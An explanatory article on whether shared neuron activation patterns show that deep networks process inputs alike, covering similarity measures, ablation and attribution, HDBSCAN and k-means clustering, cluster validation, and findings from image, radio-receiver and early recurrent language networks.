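# Shared Neuron Activation Patterns as Evidence of Common Processing in Deep Networks

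## What is an activation pattern, and what counts as common processing?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training, rather than a programmer, adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are mostly right, and no one knows quite how the finished network works. One way to study it is to run many inputs through it and record which units respond to each. Some groups of inputs activate much the same units, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that the network processes the members of a group in the same way. For example, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, searched the layers of image classifiers for such groups and described their members as inputs that a layer treats similarly.

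The phrase "treats similarly" is ambiguous. It could mean that the layer turns two inputs into similar numbers, that the same parts of the network produce both outputs, or that the network works out both answers by the same steps. Evidence for the first meaning is easy to collect, but it does not automatically support the other two.

### Neurons, profiles and patterns

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Much of the theory concerns one activation function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Neurons that process the same incoming numbers in parallel form a layer.

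Suppose five inputs pass through a layer of four ReLU neurons, N1 to N4. The activations below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Input | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | Binary pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1111 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1100 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1111 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0011 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1100 |

The four activations in a row are that input's activation profile. The last column gives its binary activation pattern, with a 1 for each neuron whose activation is above zero and a 0 for each other neuron. *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule to one layer at a time. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to all hidden layers and joins the results into one long pattern. Two inputs that agree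 on the long pattern have far more in common than two that agree in a single layer. Inputs share a pattern when their profiles or binary patterns are identical, or close under a stated distance measure. B and E have identical binary patterns, and so do A and C.

Language models are usually transformers, whose layers alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward block, which works on each position separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces neurons, meaning the hidden units inside the feedforward block, and counts the same unit at two positions as two separate items. A row of the table would then stand for one token (a word or a piece of a word) in its context, and a sentence would fill many rows.

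### Two measures of likeness

The Hamming distance between two binary patterns is the number of neurons whose on/off state differs. Cosine similarity uses the full profiles and is the cosine of the angle between them as vectors. It equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. ReLU activations are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two ReLU profiles ranges from 0 (no active neurons in common) to 1 (the same proportions throughout).

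A and B have the patterns 1111 and 1100, which differ at N3 and N4, so their Hamming distance is 2, half of the layer's four neurons. The dot product of their activation profiles is 7×8 + 7×6 + 1×0 + 1×0 = 98. Both profiles have length 10, since 49 + 49 + 1 + 1 and 64 + 36 each add up to 100. The cosine is therefore 98/(10×10) = 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

A and C have the same on/off pattern but a low cosine similarity. Both have the pattern 1111, so their Hamming distance is 0. The products of their activations add up to 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 28, and both vectors have length 10, so their cosine is 0.28. A researcher who compares on/off states would group A with C rather than B, while one who compares cosines would group A with B rather than C.

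This is because an activation of 1 counts as much as an activation of 7 in a Hamming distance, while small activations barely affect a cosine. I would not call either choice correct in general, because a small activation can matter a lot if the next layer gives it a large weight, and the table doesn't include the weights. Binary patterns do have one advantage in ReLU networks. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that two inputs with the same full pattern lie in the same linear region, where one fixed linear formula gives the output.

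Both measures ignore the overall strength of activation, as B and E show. Every activation of E is half that of B, so the Hamming distance is 0 and the cosine is 1, yet B excites the layer twice as strongly. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two profiles is 5. Researchers have to decide whether that difference should count, and *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) warns against deciding by reflex, because discarding a vector's length may be a mistake when the length encodes something like confidence. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, derive cases in simple linear models where cosine similarities are arbitrary.

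On/off states are harder to define outside ReLU networks. Modern language models typically use the smoother activation functions SiLU and GELU. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, point out that these models have no strictly zero activations, so someone has to pick a threshold for "on". To find out how many activations a model can do without, they keep the largest activations in a row until their absolute values add up to a chosen share of the row's total. With a share of 80%, A keeps only N1 and N2 (14 out of 16), so its pattern becomes 1100, while C becomes 0011 and B stays at 1100. The Hamming distance between A and B drops from 2 to 0, and the distance between A and C rises from 0 to 4, although no activation has changed.

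### Rows and columns

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the layout in general form, with one row for each input's activations and one column for a single neuron's activations over all inputs. Every comparison so far has been between rows, which shows which inputs share a pattern. Comparing columns shows which neurons fire together.

Neurons co-activate when they are active on the same inputs. A common measure, used in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), is the Pearson correlation between two neurons' columns. It is near 1 when their activations rise and fall together and near −1 when one rises as the other falls. In the table, N1 and N2 have a correlation of 0.97. N1 and N3 have a correlation of −0.87 even though both are on for A and C, so here too, counting on/off states and comparing strengths can give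 different impressions.

The two questions are easy to confuse because both start from the same table and end in groups. Bäuerle and colleagues group inputs, and they contrast their method with NeuroCartography, a tool that groups neurons and can help find redundant ones. A cluster of neurons is not evidence that the network processes any particular pair of inputs the same way, but it can weaken such evidence. N1 and N2 are near duplicates, so once A and B agree on N1, their agreement on N2 adds little, and a row comparison across many duplicated neurons will overstate the evidence.

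Neurons with similar meanings do not necessarily do the same job. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes, which are similar concepts but might serve very different functions in a model that tells the two animals apart.

### Three claims about common processing

The weakest claim, the representational one, is that the layer represents the two inputs similarly, meaning that their profiles or patterns are close by a stated measure. Once researchers have chosen the measure, they can settle this claim from the table without further experiment. A and B have similar representations at this layer by cosine, but this does not establish what later layers do with the numbers.

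The causal claim is stronger: the same components produce the output for both inputs. The components that causally produce an output, together with the way they do it, are its mechanism. Activations alone cannot show which components those are, because a neuron can be strongly active on an input without influencing the output.

The procedural claim is that the network follows the same procedure, step for step, for both inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) illustrates how different procedures can give identical answers, using the task of checking whether a list of n numbers contains each of 1 to n exactly once. One procedure sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3, ..., n. Another looks for duplicates, because a list of n numbers drawn from 1 to n with no repeats must contain them all. Both accept 3, 1, 2 and reject 1,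 2, 2. Sun and Toneva compare procedures across networks, but a single network could in principle use both, switching between them according to the input.

The representational claim can be true even when the procedural claim is false. Suppose a shop assistant has to price six items at £7 and then six items at £17. She writes 6 × 7 and 6 × 17 on the same pad, and the two notes differ by a single digit. She answers the first from memory, 42. For the second, she splits 17 into 10 and 7, multiplies each part by six, and adds 60 to 42. Someone who saw only the pad could not tell that she recalled one answer and calculated the other.

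The procedural claim also depends on the level of description. At a coarse enough level, the assistant in the example did do the same thing twice, because she multiplied a quantity by a price both times. Sun and Toneva's definitions make any account of a network's procedure relative to a chosen level of abstraction. A claim that two inputs go through "the same procedure" therefore needs the level stated, because otherwise a vague enough description of both can make it true.

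The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction between three levels of analysis for information-processing systems, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. These levels match the three claims only loosely, since Marr put representations and procedures on one level. They still help show that two inputs can pose the same problem without the network solving them the same way, much as birds all obey the same aerodynamics but differ in how they flap and soar. If a network labels two photographs "dog", they share a problem and an answer, but this establishes none of the three claims.

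The claims run from weak to strong according to how much each asserts about the computation, but a stronger claim does not necessarily imply a weaker one. For example, a network might add 2 and 3 by the same steps as 70 and 80, even though the two sums have quite different activation profiles.

### Clustering, interventions and attribution scores

Clustering is the usual way to find shared patterns among thousands of inputs. It groups items by their distance from one another, without using labels. In the table, grouping by cosine puts A, B and E in one cluster and C and D in another, whereas grouping by identical binary patterns puts A with C, B with E, and D alone. Either result supports a representational claim, but only relative to the measure used.

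Evidence for a causal claim comes from intervention, which means deliberately changing activations or removing components to see how the output changes. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component or replaces its activation with a neutral value. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the common replacements: zero, the component's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on another input. They call the last one interchange ablation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls it patching and treats it as separate from ablation, which seems clearer because an activation from another input is hardly neutral.

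To illustrate an intervention, suppose the toy layer's output is 2×N1 − N4, so that N2 and N3 have no influence on it. Input A then gives 14 − 1 = 13. Ablating N1, by setting it to zero, lowers the output to −1, a fall of 14. The same ablation lowers the output by 16 for B, 8 for E, 2 for C and 0 for D. N1 therefore produces much of the output for A, B and E, which is evidence for a causal claim about those inputs. N2 is just as active as N1 on input A, but ablating it doesn't change the output.

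The effect of ablating N1 depends on the value that replaces its activation. N1's average over the five inputs is 4, which is also its activation on E, so mean ablation leaves E's output unchanged, while zero ablation reduces it from 8 to 0. These results do not conflict, because zero ablation silences N1, while mean ablation removes only what is distinctive about its response to E. A report that "ablating N1 had no effect" is therefore useful only if it gives the replacement value. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference dataset among the choices that researchers often leave implicit even though the outcome depends on them.

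Interventions are slow in a large network because each component needs its own run. An attribution score is a faster estimate of how much a component contributed to the output on one input. One simple form multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all components. For input A, the scores are 7×2 = 14 for N1, 7×0 = 0 for N2, 0 for N3 and 1×(−1) = −1 for N4.

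In the toy layer, the scores match the effects of zero ablation exactly, but only because the output is a weighted sum. If a further ReLU neuron subtracted 10 from that sum before passing it on, input A would give 3. Setting N1 to zero would then lower the output by only 3, to 0, although the gradient at A would still be 2 and N1's attribution score would still be 14. Deep networks contain many such nonlinearities, so researchers tend to use the scores to shortlist neurons and then intervene to check them. Arora and colleagues, for example, take the neurons with the highest scores as a proposed circuit (the subset of components put forward as the mechanism for a behaviour) and then ablate everything else in the original model.

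## How are inputs grouped by their activation patterns?

Five inputs and four neurons fit in a table small enough to sort by eye. A single layer of an image classifier can output 200,000 numbers for one photograph, and researchers want to compare thousands of photographs. Bäuerle and colleagues automated the job in five steps: choose a layer, record its activations, summarise them over image positions, rescale them, and cluster the resulting profiles. The procedure needs only a trained network and a set of inputs. Its groups bear on the representational claim. (Clustering attribution scores instead of activations gets closer to the causal claim.)

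### Choosing a layer and recording activations

The groups differ between layers. Bäuerle and colleagues followed a photograph of a moving van through ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The van first fell into a group of objects in nature, then into a group of vehicles in a later layer, and finally into a group of moving vans in the prediction layer. So a claim that a network groups two images together is incomplete without the layer.

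Early layers gave fewer groups, and people found those groups harder to interpret. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest this is because early units respond to things like colours and line segments, and two photographs of dogs may share few line segments even if both show fur and a snout. Groups in the prediction layer are easy to interpret but less informative. Each unit there stands for one label, so a group of dogs mostly repeats the network's prediction of "dog".

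After choosing a layer, they ran the inputs through the network and stored that layer's activations. For the large networks, they used 1% of the 1.2 million training photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and the whole procedure took about an hour per layer.

### Summarising over image positions

A convolutional unit applies the same filter at every position in an image, so it outputs a grid of activations instead of a single number. The fourth stage of ResNet-50 has 1,024 such units, each with a 14-by-14 grid, which makes 200,704 activations per photograph. If the clustering compared these grids position by position, a dog on the left of one photograph would not match the same dog on the right of another. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore use one of four methods to reduce each grid to one or two numbers. The table applies each method to a made-up unit with only four positions.

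| Activations at the four positions | Maximum | Range (lowest, highest) | Mean | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 0, 8 | 2 | 2, 3.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 0, 8 | 2 | 2, 3.5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2, 0 |

All four summaries give the first two rows the same values, as intended, but their results differ for the third. The mean can be the same for a strong response in one place and a weak response everywhere. Adding the standard deviation distinguishes these cases. The maximum also distinguishes them, but one small bright patch can determine its value. After a ReLU, the range adds little to the maximum because the lowest activation is usually zero.

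The choice of which statistics to keep from each grid changed the groups found in an early layer of Inception V3, another ImageNet classifier. With the maximum or the range, photographs with an artificial white background fell in the same group as photographs that merely contained bright areas. With the mean, the white-background photographs formed three separate groups, and with the mean and standard deviation, most of them formed a single group. The network and the photographs were the same each time, so whether a white-background group appears depends partly on the statistics used.

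### Why scaling matters

Some neurons have much larger activations than others, and Euclidean distance gives more weight to those neurons. Suppose the maximum activation over a dataset is 1 for neuron 1 and 10 for neuron 2, and consider three inputs F, G and H.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, scaled | Neuron 2, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| G | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
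| H | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

On the raw values, the distance from F to G is √(0.8² + 0.5²) = 0.94 and the distance from F to H is √(0.1² + 2²) = 2.00, so F is nearest to G. Dividing each neuron by its maximum changes these distances to √(0.8² + 0.05²) = 0.80 and √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22, so F is now nearest to H. Neuron 1, which is nearly inactive for G and close to its maximum for F and H, had little influence on the raw comparison.

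Bäuerle and colleagues divide each unit's activations by its largest absolute activation over the dataset. They argue that a unit's raw activation range doesn't indicate its importance, which also depends on the next layer's weights. They also wanted zero to stay zero, since a zero activation means the unit's feature is absent.

Giving every unit the same range still assumes that all units are equally important, which can give some too much weight and others too little. A unit that never rises above 0.01 gets stretched until its tiny fluctuations count as much as any other unit's signal. A single unusual image can also compress the rest of a useful unit's values. If one photograph drove neuron 2 to 100, the scaled distance from F to H would drop to 0.10 and neuron 2 would hardly affect the result. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale less dependent on a single image, but it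 also inflates units that barely vary.

### How HDBSCAN differs from k-means

With k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each profile to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its profiles, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every input ends up in a group, even if its profile is unusual. Bäuerle and colleagues ruled out k-means because nobody knows in advance how many concepts a layer has learned. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm by Campello, Moulavi and Sander that groups inputs in dense regions and can leave the rest ungrouped.

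The documentation of hdbscan, a software library that implements the algorithm, breaks it into steps. To illustrate them, suppose seven inputs have one activation each: 0, 1, 2, 6, 11, 12 and 13.

HDBSCAN first measures how isolated each input is by its core distance, the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. With m = 2, the input at 6 has a core distance of 5, and no other input has one above 2. It then replaces the distance d(a, b) between two inputs with the mutual reachability distance:

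max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

The inputs at 2 and 6 are 4 apart, but their mutual reachability distance is 5. This measure places isolated inputs farther from all the others, which stops a stray input from linking two groups.

The next step can be pictured as linking every pair of inputs, then gradually lowering a threshold and cutting every link longer than it. Just below 5, the input at 6 loses its last links and the others separate into {0, 1, 2} and {11, 12, 13}. Just below 2, both triples break into single inputs. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size, and any smaller fragment is treated as inputs dropping out of a group, not as a new group. With a minimum of three, the two triples are groups and the input at 6 is noise. Neither triple would qualify with a minimum of five, the value Bäuerle and colleagues used.

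On real data, this produces a tree in which large groups split into smaller ones. The last step picks groups from the tree. HDBSCAN scores a group by how long it lasts as the threshold falls. For each member, it takes 1 divided by the distance at which the member drops out, subtracts 1 divided by the distance at which the group first appeared, and adds up the results. Each triple scores 3 × (1/2 − 1/5) = 0.9. The standard rule, called excess of mass, keeps a large group if it scores higher than the groups inside it combined. The alternative takes the groups at the tips of the tree, which hdbscan's *API Reference* describes as giving the finest and most homogeneous division. Bäuerle and colleagues chose the tips because they found the coarser groups hard to understand from the images.

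K-means with k = 2 would group the input at 6 with the lower three, moving that group's centre from 1 to 2.25. hdbscan's *Comparing Python Clustering Algorithms* argues that in exploratory work a wrong result is worse than none, so an algorithm should be willing to leave inputs out. That is a good reason to prefer HDBSCAN here, but its groups can be long chains in which each input is close to the next while the two ends are far apart. Being in the same group is then weak evidence that two inputs have similar profiles, so it is worth checking the distance between them directly.

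### The groups that Bäuerle and colleagues found

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, activations in the first convolutional layer of a small network divided images of the digit 1 into three groups: left-leaning, right-leaning and upright. All three have the same label, so the procedure found a distinction that the labels don't contain. It is less clear how much of this distinction is due to the network, because ones with the same tilt also share many pixels, and first-layer activations stay close to the pixels. This result needs a control for the similarity of the inputs.

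In a late block of ResNet50 V2, a revised version of ResNet-50, one group consisted of photographs of people holding fish. In the prediction layer, some groups for fish labels also contained only held fish, with none under water. Bäuerle and colleagues then looked at the training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, and found that almost all showed a person holding the fish. They suggest that the network may have learned the context around the fish instead of the fish. The group led the researchers to this pattern in the training data, but it does not show whether the network relies on the hands or the person, which is a causal question.

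The number of groups in a layer depended on how activations were summarized and on the number of input images. Using the mean, with or without the standard deviation, gave the most groups, and keeping the full activation grids gave few. More images generally produced more and finer groups. ResNet50 V2 had more groups than ResNet-50 despite having the same number of weights. Bäuerle and colleagues speculate that either ResNet50 V2's architecture or more learning could explain this.

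Bäuerle and colleagues tested whether people would interpret the groups in the same way. They removed the labels from the groups in several of their figures and asked eight machine-learning practitioners to give each group a short title. The titles mostly agreed. For example, people called the upright 1s "straight line" or "straight one". This shows that the selected groups look coherent to people, but we cannot infer how coherent a typical group is from eight people and a hand-picked set of groups. The practitioners also did not have to distinguish real groups from fake ones. The researchers call the test small and informal, and they accept that a concept on which people agree "might not always reflect what the model sees".

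They also acknowledge other limits. The method cannot find a concept that is missing from the input images, and different subsets of the data can give different groups. The groups are not a complete list of what a layer has learned, and they do not allow a quantitative evaluation of the network.

The 2022 study does not report how many images were left ungrouped. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran the same procedure on two late stages of ResNet-50 and found that 73% to 95% of the photographs remained ungrouped. They could not find the original code and wrote their own, so their figures may differ from those of the 2022 study. If they are roughly right, the held fish and white backgrounds are exceptions in a mostly ungrouped collection, and the method reveals little about how the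 layer represents a typical photograph.

### How many groups are there?

K-means returns k groups whether or not the data contain any. If inputs lie evenly along a line, k = 2 cuts the line in half and k = 4 cuts it into quarters. The usual measure of fit, W, is the sum of squared distances between inputs and their group's centre. It still improves, falling to a quarter of its original value with two groups and a sixteenth with four. The forum post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* used k-means in a language model, starting with k = 64 and repeatedly splitting every group in two until there were 2,048. Splitting the nouns separated physical things from social and abstract ones, but splitting the verbs left "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides, apparently because the verbs had no clear division.

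One common way to choose k is the silhouette score. For each input, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The input's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which is near 1 if the input is well inside its group, near 0 on a border, and negative if another group would suit it better. In the seven-input example with k = 2, the input at 6 has a = 5 and b = 6, so its silhouette is only 0.17. A researcher computes the average silhouette for several values of k and takes the highest.

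The silhouette score is undefined for k = 1, so it can't show that there are no groups. Inputs spread evenly along a line have no groups, yet splitting them into two halves gives an average score of about 0.63. The score also favours compact, rounded groups over curved ones. Inria's tutorial *Non-convex clustering using HDBSCAN* reports a score of 0.472 for k-means on a toy dataset where HDBSCAN's groups match intuition better. Scores from different datasets are not strictly comparable, but the evenly spread inputs score higher than the toy dataset, which is reason enough not to treat any fixed score as proof of groups.

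The gap statistic deals with the missing case by comparing the data with structureless reference data, usually random points spread evenly over the same range. For each k,

Gap(k) = average of log W for the reference sets − log W for the real data

and the rule is to take the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the next one, minus an allowance for sampling error. Take the two triples without the stray input. Moving from one group to two divides W by 46. For six evenly spaced inputs over the same range, it divides W by only 4.4, so the second group improves the fit far more than it would without any structure. If the gap is already largest at k = 1, the method reports a single group.

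A large gap doesn't guarantee separate groups, because the gap also depends on the reference data. Neurons in a layer tend to be correlated, so activation profiles may lie along a thin curve instead of filling a box. Clusters then fit the profiles much better than they fit evenly spread reference points, even though the curve has no natural breaks. Drawing the reference data from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same correlations as the real activations makes the test stricter, but a strongly curved continuum could still produce a large gap.

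HDBSCAN doesn't require choosing k, but the number of groups it finds still depends on the minimum cluster size, the value of m and the rule for picking groups from the tree. Two researchers who use HDBSCAN on the same activations can therefore report very different numbers of groups without either making a mistake.

### Checking groups by resampling and against chance

Groups that reflect something about the network should reappear when the inputs change slightly. To check this, a researcher can draw many random subsets of, say, 80% of the inputs, cluster each one, and compare the results on the inputs that two subsets share. The Jaccard index compares two versions of a single group by dividing the number of inputs in both by the number in at least one. If one version has ten images and the other has eight of those plus two different ones, the index is 8/12 ≈ 0.67. The adjusted Rand index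 compares whole clusterings by counting the pairs of inputs on which they agree and correcting for chance, so it is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The subsets should be the same size because the number of groups tends to grow with the amount of data.

Bäuerle and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison using the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A group of red trucks appeared in both sets, but a group of night images appeared only in the training set. The truck group is therefore better supported, although two samples are too few to estimate how often a group would reappear.

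Groups can also be stable across subsets of the data even when no natural boundary separates them. If points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with k = 2 will split them near the middle in every subset, producing almost the same two groups each time. Resampling can expose accidental groups, but it can't show whether a stable boundary is natural or imposed by the algorithm.

Another baseline is a random partition, in which the researcher shuffles the inputs among groups of the same sizes and computes the same score, such as the average distance within a group or the share of images with the same label. Distance is a very weak test because k-means is designed to make groups compact, so its groups will be tighter than random ones even on noise. A fairer comparison is to shuffle each neuron's column separately and cluster the shuffled table again. This preserves how often each neuron fires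 but destroys co-activation. If the real groups are no tighter than those from the shuffled table, there is no sign that the neurons fire together systematically.

The forum post tested its groups against random mixtures. It used residual-stream activations (the running vector that each transformer layer adds to) from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. In each trial, another language model saw 20 text snippets from one group and 20 decoys, each from a different group, and had to pick the real group. It was right about 97% of the time over 500 trials, even with only 64 groups. Unlike the naming test, this test could have failed on any group it sampled.

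But the snippets were only the 20 closest to each group's centre. Each of the 64 groups had about 161,000 candidates, so the test covered the most central 0.01% and gave no information about the borders between groups. The 20 nearest neighbours of almost any point might also look alike, even if the groups aren't separate. The result is therefore good evidence that nearby activations belong to similar text, which is a claim about representation, but much weaker evidence that the model has 64 distinct categories.

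### The 2025 refinement for radio receivers

Tuononen and colleagues wanted more stable clusters, and they were mainly interested in DeepRx, a neural network that recovers transmitted bits from a noisy radio signal. People can't name a group of radio signals by looking at it, as they can with a group of butterflies. But the signals came from a simulator, so the researchers knew the exact conditions behind each one, such as its signal-to-noise ratio.

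They changed most of the steps that follow recording the activations. First, they subtract each unit's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Then they keep a smoothed histogram of each unit's activations over all positions, sampled at ten points, instead of a single average. They compare these histograms with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. They also try the excess-of-mass rule as well as the tips of the tree.

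When groups were taken from the tips of the tree, with a minimum size of five, the new method did not reduce the share of ungrouped photographs in ResNet-50. At 10,000 photographs, it left 84% ungrouped in the last stage, compared with 76% for the original method. Choosing groups by excess of mass instead did reduce the share, with either set of summaries.

The claim of greater stability is about changes to the clustering settings, not resampling. In one DeepRx layer, with 40,000 signals and the excess-of-mass rule, raising the minimum cluster size from 11 to 13 increased the number of ungrouped signals from 8,935 to 37,495 under the original summaries, but only from 18,543 to 18,595 under the new ones. The new summaries were more stable over that range but sensitive elsewhere. Raising the minimum size from 3 to 7 increased their number of ungrouped signals from 316 to 22,137.

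Neither version found convincing groups in the receiver. With settings that left few signals ungrouped, the original method put 38,373 of the 40,000 signals into one cluster and 13 into two tiny ones. The refined method produced one cluster of 33,063 and seven with 5 to 14 members. Membership in a large cluster gives almost no information about a signal. In the refined version, the signal-to-noise ratios in the large cluster had a mean of 7.45 decibels and a standard deviation of 10.11, almost the same as across the simulator's full range of −10 to 25. DBCV, a validity score for density-based clusters that ranges from −1 to 1, was 0.06 for the original clustering and 0.01 for the refined one.

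Tuononen and colleagues also tested the clusters on unfamiliar signals, whose echoes arrived over a much longer interval than any in the receiver's training data. The original method placed 745 of 4,790 such signals in a cluster, while the refined method placed only 2. However, the share of familiar test signals placed in a cluster also fell, from 92% to 79%. The researchers treat the result as an indirect sign of better clustering. It is more convincing as evidence that the refined method separates familiar signals from unfamiliar ones more strictly, since even a single large cluster could do that without dividing the familiar signals into meaningful groups.

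Projecting the activations onto two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together, produced a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. An engineer might expect this, because conventional receivers also adjust gradually as noise increases. UMAP can mislead, though, because it sometimes tears a continuous shape into pieces. In another layer, clustering after UMAP had reduced the activations to five dimensions gave 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Clustering without UMAP gave 139, which were easier to interpret.

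Radio signals may not be a special case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) refer to growing evidence that many concepts in neural networks lie along smooth, low-dimensional shapes instead of each having an independent direction. In those cases, any division into groups is partly arbitrary, and two inputs on either side of a border may be more alike than two at opposite ends of the same group. To find which inputs share a pattern, a researcher can then skip the clustering and look up each input's nearest neighbours.

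## What groups have been found in image and language networks?

Researchers were grouping activation profiles decades before they had networks with millions of neurons. Early studies used toy sentences and handwritten digits, while recent ones use language models that solve mathematics problems. The resulting groups are usually easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell whether a group reflects something the network learned or a similarity already in the inputs. Few of the studies intervened on the network to find out what the shared activations do.

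### Nouns and verbs in a small recurrent network

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a recurrent network with 150 hidden neurons to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences. The network's hidden layer received the current word and a copy of its own previous activations, so it could carry forward information about earlier words. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a 29-word vocabulary, using templates such as a human, a verb of destruction and a fragile object ("woman smash plate"). Elman joined the sentences without breaks into a stream of about 27,500 words.

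He coded each word as a list of 31 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position was unique to that word. In this code, "cat" is no closer to "mouse" than to "smash", so any similarity between the words' hidden activations had to come from how the words were used. The same reasoning does not apply to the tilted 1s that Bäuerle and colleagues found in MNIST, because images with the same tilt share pixels, which could itself make their activations similar.

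After six passes through the stream, the network's outputs came close to the true next-word frequencies, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. Elman then froze the weights, recorded the hidden activation profile for every word in the stream, and averaged each word's profiles over all its contexts. He applied hierarchical clustering, which places similar items on neighbouring branches of a tree. The main division was between nouns and verbs. Verbs split by whether they required a direct object, allowed one, or never took one. Nouns split into animate and inanimate, animates into humans and animals, and animals into large and small. The network was not given these categories, although the program that wrote the sentences had used them.

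Elman reports Tony Plate's objection that averaging over contexts could give all nouns similar profiles even without learning. The hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words. To check this, Elman clustered all the individual profiles. The tree kept its shape, and no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. This rules out averaging as the cause, but the individual profiles still depend on the preceding words. Clustering profiles from an untrained network on the same stream would have tested the objection more directly.

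In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran 10,000 new sentences through the frozen network. Zog took man's place in the tree. Its input position had always been zero during training, so the network had learned nothing about it and must have placed it using the words before it. Elman compared this to how people guess the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its position in a sentence. The result also supports part of Plate's point, since shared preceding words were enough to give two words similar profiles in the trained network.

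Other researchers soon applied cluster analysis to the same kind of network. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) used an early version of Elman's design on strings from a finite-state grammar, which is a set of nodes with permitted moves between them. They found that the hidden activations encoded information about the whole path through the grammar. In a longer account, McClelland and his co-authors report that the activation patterns came to match the grammar's nodes when the network had as few hidden neurons as possible. But a network could recognise the grammar perfectly without this match, so a network with no tidy groups may still have learned the grammar.

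### Submasks in image classifiers

By 2014, ReLU and similar activation functions had become common, and they gave researchers a natural way to record which neurons were on. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) called a binary activation pattern a "submask". They proposed that a trained network works like many overlapping subnetworks, and that similar inputs activate similar subnetworks.

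Their main example was a network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. They took the submask of the last hidden layer's 1,000 neurons for each of the 10,000 test images and projected these submasks onto two dimensions with t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP. Ten clusters appeared, one for each digit. Some 4s that the network had mistaken for 9s lay among the 9s, so the clusters matched the network's answers even when they were wrong.

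Srivastava and colleagues then measured how much information the submasks held. They classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar submasks. The table compares the error rates of this method, the network itself, and a nearest-neighbour search that used the same neurons' activation strengths.

| Dataset and network | Network's own output | Neighbours by activation strength | Neighbours by submask |
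|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.61% | not reported | 1.58% |
| MNIST, maxout | 1.16% | 1.21% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10, maxout | 9.94% | 10.11% | 11.36% |
| CIFAR-100, maxout | 34.49% | 41.37% | 43.63% |

A maxout network passes on only the largest activation from each small group of neurons, and a submask records which neurons had those activations. The first row corresponds to 161 errors for the network and 158 for the submasks, a difference too small to mean anything. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, the submasks did 9 percentage points worse than the network. Only 2.3 points of this came from discarding the activation strengths, and the remainder came from classifying by neighbours instead of using the rest of the network. On ImageNet, the correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.5% of images, compared with 20.4% for the submasks.

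These results show that the on/off states alone hold much of the information needed to identify the object. This is expected in the last hidden layer, because training pushes the layer just before the output to separate the ten digits. Finding ten clusters for the ten labels therefore adds little to what we already know from the network's answers.

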